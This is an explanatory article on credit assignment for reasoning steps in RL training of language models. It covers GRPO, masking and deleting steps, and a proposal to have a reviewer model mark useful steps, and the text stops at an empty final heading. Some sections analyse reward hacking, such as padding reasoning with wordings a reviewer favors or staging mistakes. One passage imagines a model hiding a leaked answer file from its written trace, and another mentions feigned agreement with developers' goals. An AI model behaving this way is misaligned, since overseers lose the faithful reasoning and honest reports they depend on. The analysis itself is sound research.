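# Reward design for intermediate reasoning steps in language model training

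## How reward reaches the steps of a chain of thought

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers now train many such models to write out their working, called the chain of thought, the trace or the reasoning, before they answer. They do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is usually an outcome reward, meaning that it depends only on the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, credits two of the company's researchers with showing that outcome-based reinforcement learning brings out long chains of thought.

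Reward design for intermediate steps concerns the text between the question and the answer. A developer can reward each step individually, penalize it or score it zero. A developer can also cut or rewrite parts of the reasoning and train the model on the edited version. Developers usually want better accuracy and shorter reasoning, and some also want the written reasoning to remain good evidence of what the model is doing.

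In reinforcement learning, dividing a result among the decisions that led to it is called credit assignment. It is difficult here because one score has to cover a lot of text. A typical attempt is about 500 tokens long for grade-school arithmetic and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem (Zhang, 2026).

### One problem, four attempts

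A shop sells pens at 3 dollars each and takes 6 dollars off the bill. What do 12 pens cost? Suppose the model writes:

1. 12 × 3 = 36.
2. Pencils are usually cheaper than pens.
3. 36 − 6 = 30.

The model then answers 30. Each line is a step, meaning a segment that the trainer treats as one unit. A step can also be a sentence, a paragraph or a marked block. The whole attempt, including the reasoning and the answer, is called a rollout.

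The trainer samples four rollouts of this problem from the model. A program compares each final answer with 30 and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Two rollouts are correct, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Suppose both correct rollouts match the one above. One of the wrong rollouts has the same multiplication and remark about pencils, but then adds the discount instead of subtracting it and answers 42.

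### The policy-gradient update

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reduces the update to the product of how good the result was and the direction to move the parameters to make a token more likely.

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

θ is the model's parameters, and *a*ₜ is the token at position *t*. The context *s*ₜ is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and π is the probability that the model gives the token in that context. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability. Ψₜ is a number that makes the token more likely in that context if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. If Ψₜ is zero, the token makes no contribution of its own to the gradient.

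The formula comes from differentiating the average reward to find how to raise it. The average reward is the sum of the rewards of all possible rollouts, each weighted by the rollout's probability. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the average reward is an average, over sampled rollouts, of the reward times the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. A rollout's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In this simplest version, Ψₜ is the reward of the whole rollout and is the same for every token.

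With rewards of 0 and 1, the simplest version can only make sampled outputs more likely, which is inefficient. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model could already expect. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimisation, shows that subtracting any quantity that depends only on the context leaves the expected update unchanged, and a well-chosen baseline makes the update less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a rollout or a step did than the average expected at that point.

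### One number for the whole rollout

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheap way to get the baseline, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The trainer samples a group of rollouts for one question and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

For the pen problem, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO then assigns each rollout's advantage to every token in that rollout. *CARM* (2026), a paper about dropping whole responses from the update, still describes a single advantage per response as the conventional form.

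If all four rollouts had been right, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group. If only one had been right, it would have received an advantage of about +1.73 and the three failures about −0.58 each, so a success gets more weight when it is rare. Some trainers leave out the division by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages in the pen example ±0.5.

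Training often takes several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts, so GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. Once that ratio has moved too far from 1 in the direction the advantage favors, GRPO stops pushing the token's probability further that way.

The length of a rollout also affects how much each token contributes to the update. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout separately, so each token in a longer rollout gets less weight. In Lambert's small demonstration, each token of a four-token answer has a gradient of 0.25, while each token of a seven-token answer has a gradient of only 0.14. Padding a wrong answer with extra text therefore reduces the penalty per token. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that most training libraries have adopted an average over all tokens in the batch,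 which gives every token equal weight.

### Why the pencil remark earns +1

In a correct rollout, the multiplication, the pencil remark and the subtraction all receive +1. In the rollout that ended at 42, the multiplication receives −1 even though it was just as correct. Uniform credit seems unjustified in a single rollout, and the argument for it depends entirely on averages across many rollouts.

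If the pencil remark has no influence on the answer, it is equally likely to appear before right and wrong answers, and the expected update to its tokens is zero. This is because a reward that does not depend on a token contributes nothing, on average, to that token's update, which is also why trainers can subtract a baseline. But the individual updates are not generally zero. *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course (Brunskill, 2026) describes the whole-return estimate as "unbiased but very noisy".

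Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, and an irrelevant remark appears in two of the four at random. The chance is one in six that both rollouts with the remark are correct, and one in six that both are wrong. So in a third of such groups, training clearly reinforces or discourages the remark by luck. More rollouts reduce this noise, but longer traces contain more sentences that it can affect. Zhang calls the uniform advantage "a crude approximation" that nonetheless works for shorter attempts, which seems fair.

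### Step value and step gain

A finer method needs a measure of what each step contributed. The step value is the chance that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from the end of that step. In the pen problem, for example, the model might succeed 50% of the time from the question alone, 80% after writing 12 × 3 = 36, still 80% after the pencil remark, and 100% after the subtraction.

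The step gain is the change in value across the step:

| Point in the rollout | Chance of success from here | Step gain |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.5 | |
| After the multiplication | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| After the pencil remark | 0.8 | 0 |
| After the subtraction | 1.0 | +0.2 |

The gains add up to 0.5, the difference between the starting value and certain success, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. This is also the reward of a correct rollout minus the group mean, which is GRPO's advantage before dividing by the standard deviation. Uniform credit gives the full 0.5 to every step, while step gains divide it among the steps. In the rollout that ended at 42, the values are 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, so the gains are +0.3, 0 and −0.8, which sum to −0.5. The correct multiplication still gets +0.3 even though the final answer was wrong.

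Trainers have to estimate a step's value because they can't read it off the text. The older algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a separate network to predict it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) instead feeds the partial text back to the model, samples fresh continuations and takes the share that succeed, then applies one advantage to all the tokens of a step. The paper notes that most steps leave the chance of success unchanged. The sampled estimates are also noisy. With eight continuations per point and a true success rate of 0.8, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.14, and the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.2. An irrelevant remark could therefore easily look as useful as a necessary calculation.

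A step value describes one model at one moment in its training. If a stronger model solves the pen problem 99% of the time from the question alone, the multiplication step can add almost nothing to its success rate, although the step is as correct as before. A false statement can have a gain of zero if the model reliably corrects it two lines later. Correctness and contribution are therefore separate properties, and a score for one may be a poor guide to the other. Zhang similarly argues that scores from judges (language models that label or score steps) and process reward models (models trained to score steps) are proxies until someone checks them against actual continuations or interventions.

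### Four treatments of the pencil remark

If a correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and the trainer has identified the pencil remark as useless, the trainer can handle that remark in four ways.

| Treatment | Multiplication | Pencil remark | Subtraction | Reasoning before the subtraction in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform credit | +1 | +1 | +1 | multiplication, pencil remark |
| Credit mask | +1 | 0 | +1 | multiplication, pencil remark |
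| Penalty | +1 | −0.5 | +1 | multiplication, pencil remark |
| Deletion | +1 | absent | +1 | multiplication |

A credit mask removes chosen tokens from the update but leaves them in the text. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) implements one by multiplying each token's term in GRPO by 0 or 1. It uses 0 for the tokens of the final answer but still computes the reward from that answer. The same factor can also mask a reasoning step.

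The masked remark stays in the context. Trainers already rely on this when a model uses tools, because the rollout then includes search results or program output that the model did not write. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes a procedure in which the trainer runs the whole sequence through the model in one pass and reads off log-probabilities only at the tokens the model produced. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) points out that masking a token saves little computation in that forward pass, since later tokens still depend on it. With the pencil remark masked, the model learns to subtract after a remark about pencils, but it gets no direct push to make such remarks more or less often.

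The mask has to cover wrong rollouts too. If a trainer applies it only to correct ones, the remark receives 0 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong. That averages −0.5 on the pen problem, so training penalizes a remark it was meant to treat as neutral. A smaller problem arises if the trainer divides each rollout's total by its count of unmasked tokens, because masking half of a rollout then doubles the weight of every remaining token.

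The success rates do not justify a penalty of −0.5 for the remark. Its step gain is zero, so it did not make a correct answer less likely. A negative reward would serve some other goal, perhaps shorter traces.

The effect of the −0.5 also depends on where the trainer enters it. In the table it is the remark's advantage and affects no other step. A trainer could instead enter it as a process reward, a reward given to an individual step. Under the process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, call summing future rewards the canonical form of credit assignment. If we ignore normalisation and give the final step +1 for the right answer, the multiplication and the pencil remark get +0.5 each, and the subtraction gets +1. The remark still has positive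 credit despite its penalty, and the multiplication has lost half of its credit even though nothing was wrong with it. Over many rollouts the remark does become less likely, because rollouts without it earn more, but the trainer is again relying on averages.

### What deletion changes

Deleting the remark about pencils changes the context as well as the credit. The training text then goes straight from 12 × 3 = 36 to 36 − 6 = 30, so the +1 on the first token of the subtraction teaches the model to subtract immediately after multiplying. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1, so making this token more likely makes others less likely, including the one that begins the remark. Deletion therefore discourages the remark even though no token receives negative credit. Masking does not have this effect, because the remark stays in the context and the model is never trained to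 skip it.

The edited trace is also no longer text that the model sampled. This is a problem for the policy-gradient formula, whose derivation averages over rollouts drawn from the current model. GRPO's ratio corrects for rollouts from a slightly older copy of the model, but not for cuts, whether the trainer keeps the stored probabilities or recomputes them. Suppose the model opened the subtraction with probability 0.9 after the pencil remark, and would open it with probability 0.6 directly after the multiplication. If the trainer keeps the stored 0.9, the ratio starts at 0.67 before any update. If the trainer recomputes that probability on the edited text, the ratio starts at 1, as though the model had sampled that text.

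How much this hurts has to be determined by experiment. Lambert notes that nearly all practical training departs somewhat from the theory, because generation and updating are out of sync, yet still works. Removing one unnecessary sentence is probably a mild departure. Removing the multiplication is more serious, because the model would then learn to write 36 − 6 without showing where the 36 came from.

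Many trainers avoid the formal problem by using supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a fixed collection of texts. *DeepSeekMath* compares training methods and gives every token in fine-tuning a coefficient of 1, regardless of where the text came from, so an edited trace can be used like any other. The drawback is that wrong rollouts go unused, because imitation has no negative coefficient to push the model away from them.

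Replacing a step raises another difficulty because an editor writes the new words. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the rule that the loss should cover only tokens the model produced. The rule is meant for tool outputs, but it applies equally to a bridging sentence such as "now take off the discount" that replaces the pencil remark. If that sentence has zero weight in the loss, the model learns to continue from it but gets no direct training in writing it. A developer who wants the model to write the sentence unprompted has to include the editor's words in the loss.

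## The argument for letting a second model decide which steps earn credit

Before a trainer can mask or edit a step, someone has to decide which steps were useful. In *Deliberative Credit Assignment*, a LessWrong post, Florian Dietz proposes giving that job to a second language model. Dietz describes the idea as theoretical, with experiments planned. *Split Personality Training* presents later results from a sister project, which trains a second persona inside a model to report the model's misbehavior. Dietz's website lists that project but no experiment on Deliberative Credit Assignment, so for now the proposal rests on its arguments and on results from related methods.

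The proposal aims to improve reasoning by assigning credit more precisely, and to make that reasoning faithful. Dietz defines faithful reasoning as text that includes every piece of information that could have served as a decision point in the model's internal reasoning, except what is obvious. Dietz hopes that developers will adopt the method because it improves performance, and that they will get faithful reasoning as a by-product.

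### The reviewer and the two approaches

The model in training, which Dietz calls the assistant, solves a problem as usual, and a check on the result determines whether it earns a reward. Then a separate judge, the reviewer, reads the chain of thought, divides it into steps and works out how they fit together. In Dietz's example, the assistant has to find the largest rectangle a farmer can enclose with 100 feet of fencing. The reviewer labels one sentence as a given fact and the next as the task. Later, it notes that step G solved the problem, step F failed and step E helped by suggesting G.

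The developer explains the goal in the prompt instead of giving the reviewer a fixed rule for what counts as useful. Dietz expects the marks to improve as the reviewing models do. Because models tend to confirm their own output, Dietz wants the reviewer to be a separate model, or preferably several, and wants to train only on the parts where the reviewers agree. The reviewers see the written reasoning but not the assistant's internal activity.

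Dietz suggests two ways to use the marks and wants to test both:

- Approach 1 changes the rewards. Every token in a useful step receives a reward, and every other token receives 0.
- Approach 2 changes the text. If the assistant wrote steps [A][B][C] and B was irrelevant, the trainer uses [A], a bridging sentence and [C]. The bridge says that because of what A found, the model can ignore approach B and should try C.

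Dietz predicts higher accuracy, shorter and denser reasoning, better generalization to tasks in other formats, more agreement among reviewers and more interpretable chains of thought.

### What a mask does for accuracy and length

Approach 1 is a credit mask. Masking irrelevant steps can improve accuracy only by reducing noise, because their average update is already zero. If one step in five matters and every step adds the same amount of independent noise, a perfect mask removes four fifths of the variance. (The calculations in this section are this reference's own, not Dietz's.) Random mistakes do limited harm, since a reviewer that overlooks useful steps 30% of the time, regardless of the outcome, shrinks their average update by 30% without changing its direction.

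The prediction of shorter reasoning is harder to support, because a mask does not itself discourage a step. Suppose the model writes the pencil remark in half of its rollouts, and 60% of rollouts succeed with or without it. With raw rewards of 0 and 1, going straight to the subtraction receives 0.6 on average at the point where the remark would have started, while the masked remark receives 0. The remark becomes rarer because training makes the alternative more likely. If the trainer subtracts the mean reward, as GRPO does, going straight to the subtraction also receives 0 on average, and the remark stays as common as before. With GRPO, Approach 1 should therefore not shorten reasoning much unless the useless steps also lower the success rate.

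A PhD student with some experience of reinforcement learning on language models commented on an earlier version of the post, doubting that the reviews would be worth the compute. In the student's experience with 7-billion-parameter models, generating text took more than 90% of training time, and a proper review would need a context three to four times as long as the assistant's answer. GRPO uses that compute for more rollouts and does remarkably well with the simplest possible signal. Dietz agreed that reviews would take a lot of compute, but replied that quick updates on a naive signal are a local optimum, and that more deliberate updates become useful once a model has learned what it can from the quick ones.

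As a rough comparison, if a review takes three times as much compute as the rollout, one reviewed rollout takes as much as four unreviewed ones, and averaging four rollouts cuts the variance to a quarter. The reviewer therefore has to remove more than three quarters of the variance to be the better use of compute. The perfect mask above would just manage that, but a reviewer that makes mistakes might not, and a panel of reviewers would take even more compute.

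Other methods assign step credit with less compute than a reviewer. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, calculate it from the model's own probabilities, and their training runs needed 1.5 to 2 times the compute of runs without it. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization*, hide a span of reasoning and measure how far the probability of the answer drops. A reviewer would have to outperform both these methods and uniform credit.

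### The bridging sentence

Approach 2 is more likely to shorten the reasoning, since the model trains directly on shorter text. Its weakness is that the reviewer writes the bridge with hindsight. Suppose the task is to find a factor of 221, and the assistant writes:

1. 221 is odd, so 2 is not a factor.
2. 7 × 31 = 217, which leaves 4, so 7 is not a factor.
3. 13 × 17 = 221, so 13 is a factor.

A reviewer that follows Dietz's template would replace the second line with something like "Because 221 is odd, we can ignore 7 and should try 13 instead." That reason is false, since odd numbers can be divisible by 7. The reviewer could rule out 7 only because the assistant had already tried it. A model that learns this habit will go wrong on 217, which is also odd and is 7 × 31. Cutting the second line and putting nothing in its place would also teach the model to skip 7, though without a false justification.

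The edited trace also fails Dietz's own definition of faithfulness because it omits the failed attempt at 7, which was a decision point. Approach 2 could therefore train a model to present guesses as deductions, which is nearly the opposite of its purpose.

The bridge is sound if step A contains the reason. If an earlier line had shown that 7 leaves a remainder and the assistant tried it anyway, the bridge would be true and would prevent wasted work. A developer could tell reviewers to write a bridge only in such cases, but then they would have to leave much of the ordinary trial and error in the trace. Other researchers have tested different edits. *InT*, for example, replaces incorrect steps with proposed corrections and fine-tunes the model on them.

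### Is gaming the reviewer zero-sum?

A model rewarded for each approved step has an incentive to produce steps that win approval. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a checker rewarded each sentence that the source material supported, and the model started writing correct sentences that added no information.

Dietz argues that Deliberative Credit Assignment avoids this problem. The total reward depends only on whether the assistant solved the task, and the reviewer only chooses how to divide it among the assistant's tokens. An assistant that tries to fool the reviewer is playing "a zero-sum game against itself", because it can move reward between its own tokens but can't increase the total.

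The commenter was not convinced, and expected the assistant to fill its reasoning with performative remarks like "wait, let's verify that!" Dietz replied that the total reward stays the same regardless of such displays. The commenter then asked what would stop the model from adding needless checks to problems it gets right, or making deliberate mistakes in order to catch them. The commenter also suggested specifying the reward more concretely.

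The commenter was right to ask for a specification, because the answer depends on it. The following calculation, again this reference's own, shows why with the smallest possible case. Suppose the model has two wordings for the same step, such as "the key insight is that 12 × 3 = 36" and "12 × 3 = 36", and produces each half the time. Both lead to success 60% of the time. The reviewer labels the first wording useful 90% of the time and the second 50% of the time, and these labels are independent of whether the rollout succeeds.

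A model computes a number called a logit for each option and converts the logits into probabilities. With two equally likely options, raising the first option's logit slightly increases its log-probability at a rate of 0.5 and decreases the other's at the same rate. Each option comes up half the time, so the average update to the favored wording's logit is

$$\text{push} = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\,C_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\,C_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(C_1 - C_2)$$

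where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the average credits for the tokens of the favored and the other wording. With the raw reward, *C*₁ is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and *C*₂ is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the trainer subtracts the mean reward of 0.6, a success is worth +0.4 and a failure −0.6, and the result depends on where the mask applies.

| Reward and mask | Credit for favored wording | Credit for other wording | Push toward favored wording |
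|---|---|---|---|
| Raw 0/1 reward, useless steps masked | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Mean-centered, useless steps masked in all rollouts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean-centered, useless steps masked only in successful rollouts | −0.024 | −0.12 | 0.024 |
| Mean-centered, useless steps masked in successes and useful steps masked in failures | 0.192 | 0 | 0.048 |

Dietz's claim holds in the second row, where the favored wording gets more credit when the rollout succeeds and more blame when it fails, and the two cancel. In the other rows, the model learns to use the wording the reviewer favors, even though that wording has no effect on the answer. For comparison, under uniform credit a wording would have to raise the success rate by 24 percentage points to get a push of 0.06, and by almost 10 points to get 0.024.

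The last row may be the most natural design, since it reinforces good steps in successes and penalizes bad ones in failures. *ThoughtFold* (2026) describes an existing method that does this, Mask-DPO. It trains on pairs of responses, reinforcing the correct steps in the preferred one and penalizing the errors in the rejected one. In the two-wordings case, this design produces twice the push of masking successes alone.

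Dietz also expects training to select against any gaming that does not improve the reasoning. But both wordings succeed equally often here, so the outcome reward does not select against the favored one. With raw rewards, the favored wording would gain even if it lowered the success rate from 60% to 34%, because 0.34 × 0.9 is still more than 0.30. If the trainer centers the reward and masks every rollout the same way, the wording with the higher success rate always gains.

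Even the second row holds only if the reviewer's opinion is independent of success, which would be hard to guarantee. If the reviewer prefers the first wording only in rollouts that succeed, the push is 0.024 again. A phrase like "the key insight" probably sounds more convincing before a right answer. Hiding the outcome from the reviewer would help, but a capable reviewer can often work out the answer, and Dietz wants it to identify which step solved the problem.

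There is some indirect evidence that surface wording could influence a reviewer in this way. In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) used 400 rollouts to measure how the model's probability for each token changed when the prompt called the solution correct and brilliant, or wrong and terrible. Most probabilities hardly changed. Of those that changed clearly under both prompts, more than 91% moved in the same direction both times. The large changes were mostly on words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", while those for numbers and operators barely changed. A reviewer that writes out an analysis may do better than these token probabilities suggest. Still, telling a model the outcome clearly does not by itself direct it to the steps that mattered.

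A model could also gain credit by exploiting where steps begin and end. Dietz considers whether a token could earn credit by appearing to continue a useful step, and concludes that the model could exploit this only if it knew which of its steps were useful, which training should teach it anyway. However, a fixed habit of attaching remarks to calculations could earn credit without that knowledge. If the assistant writes "Pencils are usually cheaper than pens, so 36 − 6 = 30", a reviewer that marks whole sentences will credit the remark along with the subtraction. A reviewer that divides the text into phrases could still separate them.

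### Keeping the total fixed

Approach 1, as Dietz describes it, does not keep the total reward constant. Suppose a successful rollout has ten equal steps and uniform credit gives each one +1, for a total of 10. The total falls to 3 if the reviewer marks three steps as useful, and to 9 if it marks nine. The reviewer therefore influences how strongly the model learns from the whole rollout. To keep the total at 10, the trainer has to renormalize, which means giving each step about 3.33 when three are marked useful.

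Several related methods redistribute credit within a response while keeping the total fixed. He and colleagues reduce the credit of tokens that react strongly to outcome prompts, then rescale the rest to restore the original total. *MemCalib* (2026), a paper on how AI agents use stored memories, moves credit between tokens but keeps each response's average advantage the same. Ielanskyi and colleagues require the weights in a rollout to sum to 1, and argue that without this condition the best policy changes.

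*Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) proves that moving reward around within a trajectory doesn't change which policies are optimal, as long as every trajectory keeps its total reward. This holds because each policy's average total reward stays the same.

This argument proves Dietz's zero-sum claim only for a learner that maximizes the total. In Approach 1, each token learns only from its own share. Suppose the two-wordings example has one more step, of the same length and always marked useful, and the total is fixed at 2 for a success. If the reviewer approves the wording, the two steps get 1 each; if it disapproves, the wording gets 0 and the other step gets 2. The wording's tokens still earn 0.54 or 0.30 on average, so with raw rewards the push is still 0.06. If each token instead learned from the rollout's total, the push would be 0, but the reviewer's marks would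 have no effect on the update.

Updating each token on its own share of the credit is safe if the shares are accurate. In the framework that Ielanskyi and colleagues use, the ideal redistribution gives each step its step gain. Two wordings with the same success rate have the same step gain, so the model can't earn more by switching between them. Preventing gaming therefore depends on accurate shares, and fixing their total is not a substitute.

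Renormalizing also concentrates credit on fewer tokens. If the reviewer marks one step in ten, that step gets ten times its former credit, even if the mark is a mistake. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026), which tested small models that reason about video, step-level credit at full weight lowered the training reward and gave the lowest accuracy of the methods compared, 0.842. Training was stable at a weight of 0.3.

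### Whether faithful reasoning would win out

Dietz's case for faithfulness depends on the reviewer seeing only the text. If the text is faithful, the reviewer can credit the steps that really solved the problem. Otherwise, the credit is noisy or wrong, and the model learns less efficiently. Dietz expects faithful reasoning to outcompete unfaithful reasoning over many updates, as in evolution.

However, evolution selects among competing lineages, while a training run has only one model. The model's faithful and unfaithful rollouts update the same parameters, so a skill it learns from a faithful rollout may be just as available in an unfaithful one. The update also rewards a token for the result of its own rollout, without accounting for how much the model will learn from later rollouts.

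The argument can still work indirectly. What the model learns from faithful traces may help mainly when it also writes faithfully. Faithful rollouts would then succeed more often, and the outcome reward would favor them. This pressure would probably be weak at first. With a 5-point advantage in success rate, the pressure under uniform credit is 0.0125, about half of what the biased reviewer produced when the mask covered only successes. Competition between separately trained models is closer to real evolution, since a developer can keep the run that performs best.

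Unfaithful reasoning may also be easy to review. Suppose the assistant finds the answer to the pen problem in a leaked file, then writes out the multiplication and subtraction without mentioning the file. The file was a decision point, so the trace is unfaithful by Dietz's definition. But the written solution is tidy, so the reviewer marks both calculations as useful and gives them full credit. The credit isn't noisy, but it reinforces a trace that hides where the answer came from.

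Dietz accepts that faithful reasoning may not always improve performance, since pattern matching followed by a made-up explanation could be more efficient for some problems. Dietz argues that the method would do no harm in those cases, and that complex plans, such as pretending to share the developers' goals, probably require deliberate reasoning. The claim about harm is too strong, because a reviewer that favors certain wordings can change the text even when accuracy stays the same.

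### Weak reviewers, early training and self-review

The method needs reviewers that can tell which steps mattered. The commenter thought this would be difficult even for a person and saw no evidence that current models could do it. Dietz cited *Thought Anchors*, a 2025 paper by Bogdan and colleagues, which found that certain steps have an outsized influence on the rest of the reasoning. This is evidence that important steps exist, but Bogdan and colleagues found them by resampling and by analyzing the model's attention, not by asking a judge to read the text. Dietz conceded that reviewers might not be good enough yet and suggested rerunning the experiments with each new generation of models.

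On less structured tasks, the reviewers may stop agreeing with each other. Dietz thinks this helps show where the method is reliable, and would train only on tasks where it is. But agreement is a doubtful measure of success. If the reviewers favor the same phrases and the assistant learns to use them, agreement will rise even if the reviewers are no better at identifying important steps.

Today's models may also be too unfaithful to benefit at the start, so that incorrect credit makes them worse. Dietz would respond by applying the method earlier in training and starting with mathematics and logic, where the written steps are more likely to be the ones the model actually uses. This is sensible, but a reviewer has the least to add on those tasks, because programs can check the answers and sampled continuations can estimate the value of each step.

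The last risk Dietz lists is that a model might do just as well reviewing itself. Developers would then get the performance improvement without any pressure towards faithful text, which Dietz says "could be very bad". Dietz expects outside reviewers to work better, much as people learn faster in discussion with others, but calls this an intuition to test. The commercial argument depends on outside reviewers working better, because a developer who can get the same accuracy from self-review has no financial reason to prefer a reviewer that sees only the text.

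## Measurements of which steps matter and whether a judge can tell

Masking and editing both assume that someone can tell which steps matter. Deliberative Credit Assignment leaves this to a language model that reads the text. Several research groups have instead measured by experiment how much steps matter, and two of them compared the results with a judge's assessment of the text.

### Judges against sampled continuations

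In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's importance as the change in expected reward across it, which is the step gain from the pen problem. In most of their analyses, a continuation earned the reward if it reached the same answer as the original response, even if that answer was wrong. So an important step in a wrong response is usually one that pushed the model towards its mistake.

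One of their examples shows why these steps are hard to spot. While solving a geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again. This had no effect on its chance of reaching its final, correct answer. Later it wrote a similar sentence, saying that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This second sentence led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

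The researchers took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to competition problems. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, wrote ten responses to each problem with "thinking" mode switched off. The researchers split the responses into steps at blank lines and sampled 50 continuations at each step to estimate the chance of a correct final answer. These estimates can have a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the researchers looked for lasting jumps across the whole response instead of comparing neighboring steps in isolation. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the smallest model's steps met this standard.

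Four Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters then acted as judges, rating each step's effect from −1 to 1. The researchers also fine-tuned the same models as critics, using sampled values from five of the benchmarks. They tested both on held-out responses from those five benchmarks and on the sixth, AMC 23.

The main score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the consequential steps come near the top of the ranking. A random ranking scores about 0.02. Because the sampled labels are noisy, even a perfect judge would score below 1. The researchers estimated a realistic ceiling by using half of the continuations to predict labels from the other half.

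| Fine-tuned critics on held-out responses | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Ceiling for that score | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Share of the top-ranked 0.5% of steps that were consequential | 0.55–0.60 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Ceiling for that share | 0.61–0.62 | 0.72 |

The critics identified the important steps reasonably well in wrong responses but hardly at all in correct ones. The judges without fine-tuning did worse, and the best of them reached only about a ninth of the ceiling on held-out responses. Scores were also worse when the researchers measured progress towards the correct answer instead of the model's own answer.

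The good result on wrong responses may be partly superficial, because the step that matters most in them is often the sentence that announces the final answer, which is easy to find. The judges could also be improved, since all four were mid-sized open models and each gave its ratings in a single call. The prompted judges improved with size, but the 1.7-billion-parameter critic was about as good as the 27-billion-parameter one, so using a larger model may not be enough.

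### What this means for masking successful rollouts

A trainer who masks useless steps in successful rollouts needs good judgments on the responses where the critics did worst. Of the 0.5% of steps the critics ranked highest in these responses, at least 84% were not consequential. Since about 2% of all steps in correct responses were consequential, that top group would contain only 2–4% of the consequential steps. A mask that kept more steps would catch more of the important ones, but precision stayed low at every cutoff Du and colleagues tried. Training on such a mask would discard many of the consequential steps while still rewarding many that don't matter.

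The difference between right and wrong responses causes a second problem. Suppose half of all rollouts succeed, and some kind of step has no effect on the outcome. If a critic marks it as important in 10% of successful rollouts and 50% of failed ones, the step's average credit is 0.5 × 0.1 × (+1) + 0.5 × 0.5 × (−1) = −0.2. Training would then discourage the step only because the critic marks it more often in failed rollouts.

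Many successful responses may also contain few steps that matter enough for a mask to pick out. The smallest model was more likely than not to succeed at every point from the first step onwards in 24% of its responses with thinking off and 61% with thinking on. Sampling continuations can show when no step made much difference, but at 50 samples per step, a response with 100 steps needs 5,000 continuations.

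### Removing steps

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) counted a step as important if the model could not reach the right answer without it. They studied five open reasoning models on two mathematics benchmarks, HARP and MATH-500, and kept only problems that a model solved with reasoning but rarely without it. They removed sentences that gave away the answer and cut each reasoning trace at the point where it first supported the answer.

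The researchers then deleted steps one at a time, starting with those ranked least important. They kept a deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened text was still something the model could plausibly have written. A better ranking should allow more deletions and so leave a shorter trace.

| How the steps were ranked | Steps left, HARP | Steps left, MATH-500 |
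|---|---|---|
| At random | 24–32% | 22–33% |
| By a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32–41% | 31–43% |
| By internal signals | 23–28% | 18–31% |

The ranges cover the five models. The internal signals measured how strongly the text of each step influenced the probabilities of later steps. They beat the random order in nine of the ten comparisons, but usually by only 2 to 4 percentage points. The judge did worse than random in all ten, although it was told that a step is unimportant if removing it would not affect the answer. It may have treated every line of a tidy derivation as important, including calculations that the model could redo.

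The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell important steps from removable ones. The probes were right about 80% of the time or more, while Gemini was right at most 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This comparison favors the probes because the labels came from the method based on internal signals.

The probes worked about as well on the activations of a different model that had only read the trace. Other models can therefore pick up information about removability from the text, even if a judge's written verdict doesn't reflect it. A trained probe might judge steps better than a prompted model. However, Du and colleagues' critics were also trained, and they failed on correct responses. Their task was harder because they had to find a rare 2% of steps, while the probes saw equal numbers of clearly important and clearly removable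 ones. The critics were also predicting a different kind of importance.

### Resampling steps

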